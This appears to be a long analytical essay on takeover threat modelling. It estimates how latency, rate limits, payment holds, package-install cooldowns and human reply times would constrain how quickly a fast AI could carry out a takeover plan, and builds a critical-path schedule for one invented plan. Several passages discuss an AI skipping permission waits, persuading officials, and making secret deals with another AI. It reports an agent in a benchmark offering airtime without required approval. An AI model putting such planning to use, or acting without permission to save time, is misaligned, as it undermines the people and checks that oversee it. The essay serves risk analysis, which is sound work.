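A better method or a faster chip can shorten a serial computation, but no message between distant computers can travel faster than light. Brodsky (2017), in *The Speed of Light Never Changes—Except When it Does*, puts the speed of light in an optical fibre at about 200,000 km (124,000 miles) a second, two thirds of its speed in empty space. A message and its reply on a 10,000 km cable therefore take at least 100 milliseconds.

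A wait of 100 milliseconds is short for current models. Claude Opus 5.5 writes about nine tokens in that time. But a mind 100 times faster than a human professional could do ten seconds of human thinking in the same time.

### Round trips in sequence

A round trip is the time a message takes to arrive plus the time its answer takes to return. The table below gives the shortest possible round trip through fibre over four distances. The longest distance, 20,000 km, is about the distance to the opposite side of the Earth.

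| Distance | One round trip | Equivalent human thinking time at s = 100 | 10,000 round trips in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 millisecond | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds | 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 10,000 km | 100 milliseconds | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 20,000 km | 200 milliseconds | 20 seconds | 33 minutes |

The last column is the same at any thinking speed. Suppose a model has to send 10,000 questions to a computer 10,000 km away, and writes 50 tokens before each one. At 94 tokens per second, the writing takes 89 minutes and the round trips take 17 minutes, or 16% of the total. At 750 tokens per second, the writing takes 11 minutes and the round trips still take 17, which is now 60% of the total.

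Real links are slower than the times in the table because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delays. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet’s Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) compares round-trip times between places in the United States with the minimum times allowed by the lengths of the long-distance cables. The measurements came from a large content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of websites close to their users. Measured times were within 25% of the minimum on only 11% of the routes.

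Loading a web page takes much longer than one round trip. In an article on RIPE Labs, a website about internet operations, Kühne reports that it is about 37 times slower than the speed of light would allow. Cables and equipment account for a factor of three, without which the total would be around ten. Part of that factor of three comes from the glass in the cables, so a realistic round trip takes roughly twice as long as the table shows.

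Most of the remaining slowdown comes from the protocols, the rules that computers follow when they communicate. Before a browser can request a page, it has to look up the site's address, open a connection and agree on encryption, and each step can need its own round trip. Newer protocols combine some of these steps, so the total is probably lower today. The number of round trips usually matters more than the distance, and software can reduce that number.

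### When requests can travel together

Ten thousand requests over a 10,000 km link can take 17 minutes if each one depends on the previous answer, but little more than a tenth of a second if they can all be sent at once. A program looking up the prices of 10,000 products can send all its requests together, while one negotiating with another company's automated sales system must wait for the response to each offer before writing the next.

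Some tasks fall in between. Suppose a program is looking for one record in a sorted list of a million. It can check whether the record comes before or after the middle of the list, then repeat this for the remaining half, and so on. That takes about 20 queries in sequence. It can also query 1,023 evenly spaced records at the same time. The results narrow the search to about 1,000 records, and a second batch of the same size finds the right one. This takes two round trips instead of 20, but uses 2,046 queries.

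Sending requests before knowing whether they are needed would save a person less than two seconds on a 10,000 km link, so a person would rarely bother. For an AI that thinks 100 times as fast (s = 100), the time saved is equivalent to three minutes of human thinking. A fast AI should therefore be more willing to send requests that may turn out to be unnecessary, as long as the service accepts that many.

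Running the program close to the computer it communicates with also saves time, because each round trip is shorter. Over 100 km, 10,000 round trips take ten seconds instead of 17 minutes. Trading firms pay stock exchanges to house their servers in the exchange's building for this reason. But the owner of the other computer has to offer the space, and moving closer doesn't help when the answer comes from a person.

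### Transferring large files

The time to transfer a large file is its size in bits divided by the bandwidth. Two terabytes, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, is 16 trillion bits. The transfer takes 4.4 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second and 18.5 days at ten megabits (ten million bits) per second. An extra 10,000 km of cable adds a fraction of a second to either time.

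The table below applies the same arithmetic to other files. The 900-gigabyte model is the earlier example with 900 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. The last row is that model's training text, 18 trillion tokens at about four bytes each.

| File | 10 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program of 1 gigabyte | 13 minutes | 8 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
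| Model of 900 gigabytes | 8.3 days | 2 hours | 72 seconds |
| Model of 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Training text of 72 terabytes | 1.8 years | 6.7 days | 1.6 hours |

Large data centres have links of 100 gigabits per second or more, so moving files between them seldom adds much time to a plan. The slowest link on the route limits the transfer speed, so a fast connection at one end does not help if the other end has an ordinary office line. Compression can shorten transfers of text, which typically shrinks to a third or a quarter of its size.

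A file can reach many servers much sooner if the servers that receive it also pass it on. If a company sends two terabytes to 1,000 servers one after another over a single one-gigabit-per-second link, the transfers take about 185 days. If every server that has the file sends it to another at the same speed, the number of copies doubles every 4.4 hours, and all 1,000 servers have the file within two days.

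Some links are slow on purpose. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' parameters, so that a theft would take longer and be easier to detect.

### Rate limits

Under a rate limit of 60 requests a minute, one million requests take 11.6 days, whoever sends them. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for customers whose programs use its Claude models, states that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, which would prevent a customer from sending all 60 at the start of each minute.

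Actual limits vary greatly, even within one company. The table combines Anthropic's figures with those in GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, and its REST API lets programs read and change what is on the site.

| Limit | Requests allowed | Time for one million |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, anonymous user | 60 an hour | 1.9 years |
| GitHub, requests that create content | 500 an hour | 83 days |
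| GitHub, signed-in user | 5,000 an hour | 8.3 days |
| GitHub, large companies' approved apps | 15,000 an hour | 2.8 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2, lowest standard tier | 4,000 a minute | 4.2 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest standard tier | 13,000 a minute | 1.3 hours |

Most people never notice these limits because they work too slowly to reach them. GitHub's cap on new content, which includes comments and bug reports, allows one item every 7.2 seconds. Someone who spends ten minutes writing each item uses just over 1% of the allowance. An AI doing the same work at 83 times the speed (s = 83) would reach the cap, and working any faster would not let it post more. Records of how long the work takes people therefore don't show this wait.

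Whether extra copies of the AI raise the total number of requests allowed depends on how the service applies its limits. GitHub counts anonymous requests by network address and other requests by user, so 1,000 employees with their own accounts can together make 1,000 times as many requests as one employee. Anthropic sets its limits for each organisation, so 1,000 copies of an AI working for the same customer would share one limit.

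Anthropic also limits how much text Claude Opus 5.5 can write for each customer, from 400,000 tokens a minute in the lowest of its three standard tiers to two million in the highest. At 94 tokens per second, that is enough for about 70 copies writing continuously in the lowest tier and about 350 in the highest. The limit caps how many copies can work at once but doesn't slow any single copy. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would need more than 800 times the highest standard allowance if they wrote at this speed. They don't face such a limit because they run on OpenBrain's own chips.

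Other rules limit how quickly a customer can increase its use. Anthropic's "ramp limit" lets an organisation's use of a model rise each minute by no more than a set amount above its recent peak. A customer that started at 100,000 tokens a minute and could add 100,000 each minute would need 19 minutes to reach two million tokens a minute. New customers may also start with lower limits, which rise as they build up a history, much like the quotas for rented chips. Anthropic says one reason is to prevent fraud and abuse.

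The longest wait in Anthropic's rules comes from its monthly spending caps. The cap is $500 in the lowest standard tier and $200,000 in the highest, and larger customers negotiate their own terms. A customer who reaches their cap on 3 December has to wait until 1 January, unless Anthropic agrees to raise it sooner.

Many services will raise a limit on request, which replaces part of a long technical wait with a shorter wait for a person to approve the increase. Suppose a job of one million requests starts at 60 a minute, and the supplier raises the limit tenfold after two days. The remaining 827,200 requests take another 23 hours, so the job finishes in three days instead of 11.6. The supplier can also refuse, so an estimate based only on the published limit may be too long for a trusted customer but about right for an unknown one.

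Some services limit the number of requests but let each request cover many items. GitHub's system for large files handles 100 files per request by default. An anonymous user can make 300 requests a minute, enough to download 30,000 files, so a million files take 33 minutes. At one file per request, they would take more than two days. But GitHub also limits how much work a single request can cause. GitHub's *GraphQL API resource limits* (2025) announced such a cap for an interface in which one query can ask for many related items. A query that exceeds the cap returns partial results and an error.

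### Whether rate limits are getting tighter

Companies set rate limits to keep one customer from using up shared capacity and to make abuse harder. Both reasons have become stronger as programs do more of the work people used to do by hand. In May 2025, GitHub introduced new limits on anonymous use, which it attributed to an increase in scraping, or copying data from the site in bulk (*Updated rate limits for unauthenticated requests*, 2025). Signed-in users kept their higher allowances.

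AI agents have since added to the load. In 2026, GitHub changed the individual plans for Copilot, its coding assistant, and advised users near their limits to run fewer agents in parallel. It explained that a handful of requests could now cost the company more than the price of a plan.

Anthropic's limits are some evidence in the other direction. In the lowest standard tier, Claude Opus 5.5 accepts 4,000 requests a minute, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, accepts 1,000. The limits on text are the same for both, so customers can make more requests but can't generate more text in total. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it gains from heavier use if it has the chips to serve it, whereas GitHub earns nothing from an anonymous program that copies its pages. Limits on free services therefore seem more likely to tighten than limits on paid ones, although a shortage of chips could tighten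 both.

### Holding periods and payments

A holding period, unlike the wait from a rate limit, doesn't get shorter when the job is smaller. If each action has a three-day hold, one action takes three days, and so do a thousand independent actions that start together. Ten actions that each depend on the previous one take 30 days.

Europe has recently removed most of this kind of wait from bank transfers. A standard euro transfer takes up to one business day, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *How can I send a payment from my bank instantly to another*. Banks usually settle these transfers in groups on working days, so one sent late on a Friday might arrive on Tuesday. An instant transfer arrives within ten seconds, at any hour on any day. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant transfers at no higher price than standard ones. The deadline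 for EU countries outside the euro area is July 2027, according to Finextra's *Europe’s Instant Payments Regulation and the 9 October deadline, explained* (2025).

For a chain of ten payments, where each recipient needs the money before making the next payment, the change cuts the maximum time from two weeks to under two minutes. Other parts of the process may still be slow. According to PYMNTS's *5 Things to Know as Money Movement Runs on Different Clocks* (2026), a payment can go through in the middle of a Sunday night while the systems that fund it, convert it and record it in the accounts run on different schedules.

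Faster payments also leave less time to stop fraud, and some governments have considered making certain payments slower again. The number of digital payments in India had grown 38-fold in ten years when, in April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India published *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) to seek comments on several safeguards. One was a one-hour delay on transfers of more than 10,000 rupees (a little over $100) between accounts. According to Business Today's *1 hr delay for digital payments over Rs 10000* (2026), the delay was a response to frauds in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves. During the hour, customers could cancel the payment and banks could look for signs of fraud.

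According to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), the central bank had dropped the compulsory delay by November. Its new draft lets customers name a trusted person who must approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. If that person doesn't approve a transfer within an hour, the bank cancels the transfer. Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026) gives July 2027 as the planned start. The draft would replace the proposed delay on every large transfer with a voluntary check, whose length depends on how soon the trusted person responds.

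In the United States, PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Young Kim that would allow longer holds on suspicious cheques and wire transfers. Pape (2026), in *GOP fraud plan*, reports that the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee also supports making funds available more slowly. If such proposals become law, routine payments may keep getting faster while unusual ones get slower. The average payment time would then be a poor estimate of the delays in a plan that depended on large transfers from a new customer.

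### Delays written into software

Some holding periods come from stored copies of internet address records rather than from a company's staff or opening hours. These records translate a website's name into the numerical address of a server. When someone types the name, their computer looks up the record, and computers along the way keep copies so that they don't have to look it up each time. The website's owner decides how long the copies remain valid, usually between a few minutes and a day.

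If the owner moves the website to a new server, some visitors will keep going to the old one until their saved copies of the site's address expire. With a one-day limit on those copies, the move can take a day to reach everyone. If the owner shortens the limit to five minutes at least a day beforehand, the change takes about five minutes. The owner still has to wait that day, but can make other preparations in the meantime, so the wait may not lengthen the overall schedule. Owners choose the limit, so these delays have no common trend. A shorter limit speeds up changes, but it requires more lookups and makes the site more likely to become unreachable if the address service fails for a while.

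Time locks on blockchains are stricter. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, and it can run programs that hold money. Users of some of these programs vote on changes, and a time lock then delays each approved change by a fixed period. Compound, a lending service, introduced voting in 2020, with three days to vote followed by a two-day lock. The delay gives people time to examine the new code and withdraw their money if they dislike it.

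The program enforces the lock, so no employee can waive it. Under Compound's design, even a decision to shorten the delay takes effect only after the existing delay has passed. Each project chooses its own delay, and some have separate procedures for emergencies, so two days is an example rather than a general minimum.

### Waiting periods for new software

Programmers now wait longer before using new versions of other people's code, which is the clearest recent increase in delay. Most programs include packages, which are reusable pieces of code that anyone can download from a public registry such as npm, the largest for JavaScript. Tools called package managers download packages and keep them up to date. Traditionally, a new version became available worldwide within seconds of publication, and automated tools could install it before anyone had examined it.

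GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack in which someone took over one npm contributor's account and published harmful versions of packages with more than two billion downloads a week. The community found them after about two hours, but automated tools could have installed them within minutes. A tool that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them.

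Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, counts five JavaScript package managers that added an optional waiting period in the six months starting that September. Several have since made it the default. The table shows default waits, except for the security company Snyk, whose wait for automatic upgrades is fixed.

| Tool | Wait before using a new version |
|---|---|
| npm | None |
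| VS Code, automatic updates of extensions | 2 hours |
| pnpm and Yarn, recent versions | 1 day |
| Dependabot, routine updates | 3 days |
| Snyk, automatic upgrades | 21 days |

The figures for npm and Yarn come from JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*. According to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, pnpm chose one day because the registry usually removes harmful versions within hours. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for suggesting updates, has had a three-day wait since July 2026. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), security fixes are exempt, since a delay would leave users exposed to faults that attackers already know about.

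GitHub, which runs npm, has also slowed one part of publishing. In June 2026 it began blocking accounts behind the most widely used npm packages from publishing for 72 hours after certain account changes, such as a new email address (*npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts*, 2026). The rightful owner gets an alert at the old address and has those three days to respond.

The effect of these waits on a digital plan depends on who controls the setting. An AI that is writing its own software can avoid them by using packages that are already months old or by turning the waiting period off. A developer who needs thousands of other companies to adopt a new version can't change their settings. The earliest companies may install it within minutes, but many will wait one to three days, and some three weeks. Distributions of the Linux operating system have long had similar delays.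 Nesbitt gives the example of Debian, where a new version normally spends two to ten days in a first stage before it moves to the next, and reaches the stable edition through a separate process.

Seth Larson, who asked Nesbitt to write the survey, wants all package managers to support the new waits so that people have time to intervene in automated attacks. An AI attempting a takeover would not shorten such a wait by working faster. However, programmers might decide that three days was unnecessary if defenders used AI systems to examine every new package within minutes.

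The current lengths of these waits are mostly informed guesses. Nesbitt cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have stopped most of them. GitHub chose a three-day wait after considering 21 incidents, many of which were over within hours. OpenSSF (2026), a group that works on the security of shared code, lists a talk in its October conference programme on using records of past detections to set the length. The talk is described as the first analysis of this kind. A scenario set a few years from now should therefore allow for a range of waits, perhaps from a few hours to a week.

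## Waiting for people and organisations to act

A wait for another person has no fixed length, unlike a three-day holding period. That person might act in the next minute, next month or never, and may refuse. The length of the wait depends on who receives the request, what the task is and whether somebody else could do it instead.

### How long people and organisations take

People can act within seconds once a message has their attention. People who fall for a deceptive email click its link a median of 21 seconds after opening it and take another 28 seconds to enter their details, according to DomainTools, which cites figures the telecoms company Verizon published in 2024. These times exclude the wait before someone opens the email, and most people never click. When companies send test messages to their own staff, the median click rate is 1.4% by email and 2% by phone, according to Help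 Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

Organisations take much longer, even when delay is dangerous. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix software flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 days a year earlier. They fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, so the median presumably covers only the flaws they did fix.

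Installing an update seldom takes more than a few hours. Staff probably spend the rest of the 43 days finding the affected machines, testing the update, agreeing on when to interrupt a service and doing work they consider more urgent. The typical organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before.

The wait depends heavily on the request. Verizon found that companies' suppliers fixed half of the known cases of missing or badly set up multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) within a month. They took almost eight months to fix half of the cases of weak passwords and wrongly set permissions. ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports a median of 94 days to deal with passwords and other secrets that programmers had left in code on GitHub.

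Hiring, contracts and official decisions usually take weeks or months, because several people have to agree in turn. The US government has recently averaged about 100 days to fill a job, and a presidential order of January 2025 set a target of under 80 days. A contract for a few thousand GPUs took two to six weeks even in the easy market of December 2026. The Reserve Bank of India's payment safeguards are due to start 15 months after the bank first proposed them.

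Officials can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2023, US regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and promised two days later to protect all its deposits. A scenario in which an AI creates or exploits a crisis should therefore allow for decisions within days, though they might not be the decisions the AI wants.

A takeover plan usually needs some people to act and others not to act in time, so slow organisations can both delay it and help it. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI is speeding up attacks from months to hours, while the typical fix still takes six weeks.

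### One reply, a particular reply or every reply

Suppose a plan involves asking 100 people for something, and each takes 10 days on average to reply. The plan might need a reply from any one of them, from a particular person or from all 100. The simplest way to compare these cases is to assume that the reply times are independent and exponentially distributed. With an exponential distribution, a person who hasn't replied is equally likely to do so in the next hour, however long they have had the message.

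While all 100 people have still to reply, the next reply takes an average of 10/100 days, or 2.4 hours. Once one person has replied, the next reply takes 10/99 days, and so on. When only one person is left, that last reply takes another 10 days. If n people each take m days on average, the average wait for the first k replies is

wait = m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

| Replies needed | Average wait |
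|---|---|
| Any 1 of 100 | 2.4 hours |
| Any 50 of 100 | 6.9 days |
| 1 particular person | 10 days |
| Any 90 of 100 | 23 days |
| Any 99 of 100 | 42 days |
| All 100 | 52 days |

Every row uses the same average reply time, but the longest wait is more than 500 times the shortest. If everyone replied twice as fast, the wait for all 100 replies would fall to 26 days. Waiting for only 90 of the 100, at the original reply speed, would shorten it slightly more, to 23 days.

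The total wait depends more on how many replies a plan needs, and whether it needs them in sequence, than on how quickly the average person replies. Ten requests that each depend on the previous answer take 100 days on average. Ten requests sent at once take an average of 29 days if the plan needs every reply, and one day if it needs only one.

Takeover scenarios include all of these cases. Sable can rent GPUs from any willing supplier, but Agent-5 needs the approval of one company's leaders before OpenBrain will deploy it. Agent-5 must also win the trust of most senior US officials, which is closer to needing 50 or 90 replies out of 100. Waiting for a particular person can take far longer than 10 days. In the XZ Utils case, someone spent over two years gaining the trust of a software project's maintainer.

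The formula assumes that everyone eventually replies, which is unrealistic even for people who are used to being asked. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,160 people were paid to use a chatbot for several weeks. Over five days, 81% of them completed a final survey. If each of ten people independently had an 81% chance of replying, all ten would reply only 12% of the time. With 100 people, the chance would be about one in a billion. A plan that relies on everyone replying has to allow for replacing people who don't, or going ahead without them.

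Replies are often not independent, either. If all 100 people work for one company and are waiting for its lawyers, the first and last replies may arrive on the same afternoon. Waiting for any one reply then takes about as long as waiting for all of them. Contacting more people in the same organisation saves little time, but contacting a second organisation might save more.

The exponential assumption also allows some replies to arrive within seconds, which is plausible for a yes-or-no question but not for a contract that takes a day to read. Adding one day to every reply would raise the average wait for the first reply from 2.4 hours to 1.1 days, but the average wait for the last reply only from 52 days to 53.

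### Whether persuasion shortens the wait

A persuasive AI could save time by getting people to agree sooner, or by avoiding refusals that would force it to start again with somebody else. Velez and colleagues tested two ways of changing people's minds. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

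The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the open conversation moved it by 0.49. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have changed support by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-percentage-point change is too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although there was a small detectable effect on the five-point scale, which combined three questions.

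Covert persuasion was slow partly because the chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up the policy. After five weeks, it had come up with only a third of the users in the covert group. Velez and colleagues then gave everyone an economics news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. But even among users who received the arguments, views moved by only about 0.09 points, perhaps because a typical covert conversation contained 54 words about the policy, while a typical open one contained 212.

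These results concern opinions about one policy that gets little public attention. Nobody had to do anything after changing their mind, so the 21 points do not estimate how many more people would act, and the experiment did not measure the time between agreeing and acting. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions for an average of seven minutes, then counted who signed with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported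 the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who already had.

An AI may therefore be better at hurrying someone who agrees but hasn't yet acted than at winning over an opponent. But signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing, and the participants were paid to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle outside a survey may be getting people to engage at all. A busy official, for example, might never open the message.

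Once a conversation starts, faster writing helps. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models began almost at once and wrote 294 words. The models changed opinions 4.1 points more than debaters who had practised against them, but this lead disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human speed and length. The conversations in the first of these experiments still lasted a median of 14 minutes, because the other person had to read and answer.

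Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to charity. After a median of 10 minutes, an AI had raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers had raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered another chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect from either. A plan that needs the same people to act again months later may have to persuade them again.

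Persuasion can save more time when several people must all agree than when one yes is enough. Suppose five people each have a 70% chance of saying yes, and persuasion raises this to 90%, an increase about as large as the stronger petition result. The chance that all five agree rises from 17% to 59%, which could save several further rounds of requests. If only one has to agree, the chance of success is already 99.8% without persuasion, so persuasion adds almost nothing.

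### Judging how long to wait

An AI that depends on people also has to decide when to wait, when to send a reminder and when to go ahead. Barres and colleagues tested this in CoworkerBench, where an AI agent spends a simulated workday, typically eight hours long, in an organisation whose other employees are AI models. These simulated employees take a median of 12 simulated minutes to notice a message.

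Each turn in the test takes a fixed 30 simulated seconds, so thinking uses little of the day. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, averaged 53 turns at its highest reasoning setting, or about 27 minutes. Most of the day passes only when the agent chooses to wait, so the test is designed such that agents miss deadlines more from ordering tasks badly or judging waits poorly than from being slow.

Barres and colleagues had a model classify 6,228 cases, from about 6,000 simulated days, in which agents failed to meet the test's requirements. In 573 of them, the agent waited past a deadline it knew about, often because it had set one long wait. In 450, it left for the day while work was still arriving. In 154, it asked the right person a question but acted within minutes, before they could answer.

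Stronger models made far fewer of these mistakes. Most missed deadlines were classed as work left undone, a failure that was about a fifth as common in the three best configurations as in the three worst. More reasoning also reduced such failures by 38% on average. Poor judgement about waiting might delay a plan run by current models, but it gives little reason to expect delays from the much more capable AI in most takeover scenarios.

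In one task, the agent schedules programmes for a television station and must not offer an advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra got approval first in one of its three attempts. In the other two, it offered airtime without approval, which was a mistake but also avoided the wait for the manager.

An AI that didn't care about permission could skip many of the waits for it, at the risk that somebody would notice. It would still have to wait when someone else had to do part of the work, such as writing a report that only they have the knowledge to write. An estimate of the shortest possible plan should therefore include waits for other people's work but leave out waits for permission, unless the system physically or technically prevents the AI from acting without it. An AI trying to look trustworthy would have to accept both kinds of wait.

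The agents finished each simulated day in a median of 15 minutes of real time, because nobody had to wait out the simulated delays. If the same work took a full eight-hour day in an office where people replied at the simulated speed, the agent's 15 minutes would be about 3% of the day, and waiting for other people would take up the remaining 97%.

### When the other party is an AI

Many of these waits could be shorter if companies and governments let AI agents reply on their behalf. An agreement that requires 100 messages between two parties would take people 100 days at one message a day. Two copies of Claude Opus 5.5, writing 500 tokens per message at 94 tokens per second, would need about nine minutes. If they reasoned for as long as the model does at its maximum setting, they would need less than 18 hours.

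Agent-5's secret agreement with China's leading AI is one of the easier steps to speed up if each AI can carry out its part of the deal itself. An AI that can only recommend a deal has to wait for a person to accept it, and the negotiation may then be a small part of the total time.

People seem readier to hand over work than decisions. Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals do CoworkerBench tasks themselves, often with an AI assistant. On 96 of the 173 days when people had an assistant, it did most or all of the work. But only 2 of the 55 people who answered the final survey said they would trust an AI to do a day's work like this without being checked.

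Their caution has some basis. Given three attempts at each task, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at least once on 84% of tasks but all three times on only 50%. Across all the models, 243 recorded failures involved promising something that somebody else had to approve. A company may receive such a promise in seconds and then learn the next day that it doesn't count. Companies that experience this are likely to keep a person in charge of important commitments, at least until agents become more reliable.

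Wider use of AI has not yet shortened every wait inside organisations, and at least one important wait has grown longer. Verizon found that the share of employees who regularly used AI on their work devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. Over roughly the same period, the median time to fix a known flaw rose from 32 days to 43. AI did not necessarily cause this increase, since organisations had more flaws to fix and most employees who used AI were probably using it for other work.

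Waits can also grow if the people sending requests automate before the people answering them do. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how reports of security flaws have exceeded the capacity to handle them, and how backlogs have forced some programmes to stop accepting reports. One was the programme for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

A simple queue shows how suddenly this can happen. If requests arrive at random and the time needed to handle each one is exponentially distributed, the average time from sending a request to getting an answer is

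time = 1 / (requests handled per day − requests received per day)

If an office can handle ten requests a day and receives nine, it answers each in one day on average. If it receives 9.9 a day, the average rises to ten days, and if it receives more than ten, the backlog keeps growing. An AI that sends the office hundreds of extra requests would lengthen its own wait.

Automation at the receiving end shortens the wait instead. If an AI agent in that office handled 90% of the 9.9 daily requests, only about one a day would reach a person, who would answer in under three hours on average. Even requests that needed human judgement would be answered much sooner, unless the office cut its staff to match the lighter load.

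The saving would be smaller for decisions that need a committee, a lawyer or a check on who is asking. A request from an unknown party for a large amount of money or computing power is more likely than a routine order to need one of these. Human reply times are still the better basis for estimating such steps, even when an AI agent handles most of an organisation's messages.

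## Adding up the waits along the critical path

Estimating how long a whole takeover plan would take requires combining waits like these into one schedule. A small invented plan shows how to add them up and where it is easy to make a mistake.

### A plan with five steps

The plan has no particular goal. An AI prepares, obtains computing power, fine-tunes a model and builds some software. It then needs its counterparties (the people, organisations or other AI systems whose help it needs) to act. The table gives each step's thinking time at human speed and its external wait, both in days.

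| Step | Thinking | Waiting | Can start after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Prepare | 40 | 0 | The plan begins |
| B. Obtain compute | 2 | 14 | A |
| C. Fine-tune a model | 8 | 5 | B |
| D. Build and test software | 60 | 6 | A |
| E. Counterparties act | 10 | 30 | C and D |

The waits are round numbers, but they fit the earlier estimates. Two weeks is the short end of the range for renting up to a few thousand GPUs in December 2026. Five days leaves room for a fine-tuning run of 2.9 days and a shorter second attempt. Six days is enough to run 432 tests of 20 minutes each, one after another. Thirty days is close to the average wait when a plan needs all ten replies and each person takes 10 days on average.

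Two chains of steps lead from the start of the plan to its end. The compute chain consists of A, B, C and E, and the software chain consists of A, D and E. Adding up the thinking and waiting along each chain gives its length in days:

compute chain = 60/s + 49

software chain = 110/s + 36

Step E needs the results of both C and D, so the plan takes as long as the longer chain.

| Speed-up factor (s) | Compute chain | Software chain | Whole plan | External share |
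|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 146 | 146 | 25% |
| 2 | 79 | 91 | 91 | 40% |
| 4 | 64 | 63.5 | 64 | 77% |
| 10 | 55 | 47 | 55 | 89% |
| 100 | 49.6 | 37.1 | 49.6 | 99% |
| No limit | 49 | 36 | 49 | 100% |

An AI that thinks at ten times human speed would finish this plan 91 days sooner than people would. Increasing its speed to a hundred times would save another 5.4 days, and unlimited speed would save only 0.6 more. Even then, the plan would take more than a third as long as it would take people.

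### How the critical path moves

At s = 1, the software chain is the critical path, because step D contains 60 days of thinking. The compute chain has 37 days of slack. A human manager would worry about the programmers and treat the order for compute as routine.

Faster thinking shortens the software chain more than the compute chain. Both take 64.6 days when s is about 3.8. Above that speed, the critical path runs through B and C, and the programming has slack instead. The external share jumps from 56% to 76% at that point because the compute chain contains 13 more days of waiting.

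An estimator who starts from the human schedule can easily miss this. The human critical path contains 36 days of waiting, six for tests and 30 for counterparties, so removing all the thinking from it suggests a floor of 36 days. The true floor is 49 days. The other 13 days come from steps that never delayed the human team, and records of similar human projects might not mention those steps.

The opposite mistake is to add up every wait in the plan, which gives 55 days. This counts six days of testing that run alongside the 19 days spent obtaining compute and fine-tuning. The two shortcuts are still useful because the true floor, which is the largest total of waits along any chain, always lies between their results. The human critical path is one of those chains, so its waits can't add up to more than the floor, and no chain can contain more waiting than the whole plan. If a range of 36 to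 55 days is precise enough, there is no need to work out the full schedule.

Dividing the human schedule by s gives a much worse estimate. At s = 100, the result is about a day and a half for a plan that takes seven weeks.

### Changing the waits

Changing one wait at a time shows which of them matter, and the answer depends on how fast the AI thinks.

| Change to the plan | s = 1 | s = 10 | Floor |
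|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146 | 55 | 49 |
| Compute already in hand | 146 | 47 | 36 |
| Counterparties act within 1 day | 117 | 26 | 20 |
| Both of these | 117 | 18 | 7 |
| Compute takes 6 weeks to arrive | 146 | 83 | 77 |
| Tests take 19 days instead of 6 | 159 | 60 | 49 |

Having compute at the start saves a human team no time, but it lowers the floor by 13 days. It doesn't save the full 14 days because the software chain becomes the longer one again. This row of the table applies to an AI that already controls its developer's chips, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

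The same asymmetry appears when compute gets scarcer. If the wait for compute rises from two weeks to six, the human team still finishes on day 146 because the extra four weeks fit into its slack, but the AI at s = 10 finishes four weeks later. In a shortage like that of April 2026, a four-month wait would put compute on the critical path at every speed. The human team would need 215 days, and the floor would be 155 days.

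Step D has 13 days of slack at the floor. Its tests could take 19 days without delaying the end of the plan, and making them instant would not make the plan finish sooner. At s = 10, the slack is only eight days because the programming still takes six. A better test suite would therefore help a human team but not a very fast AI following this plan.

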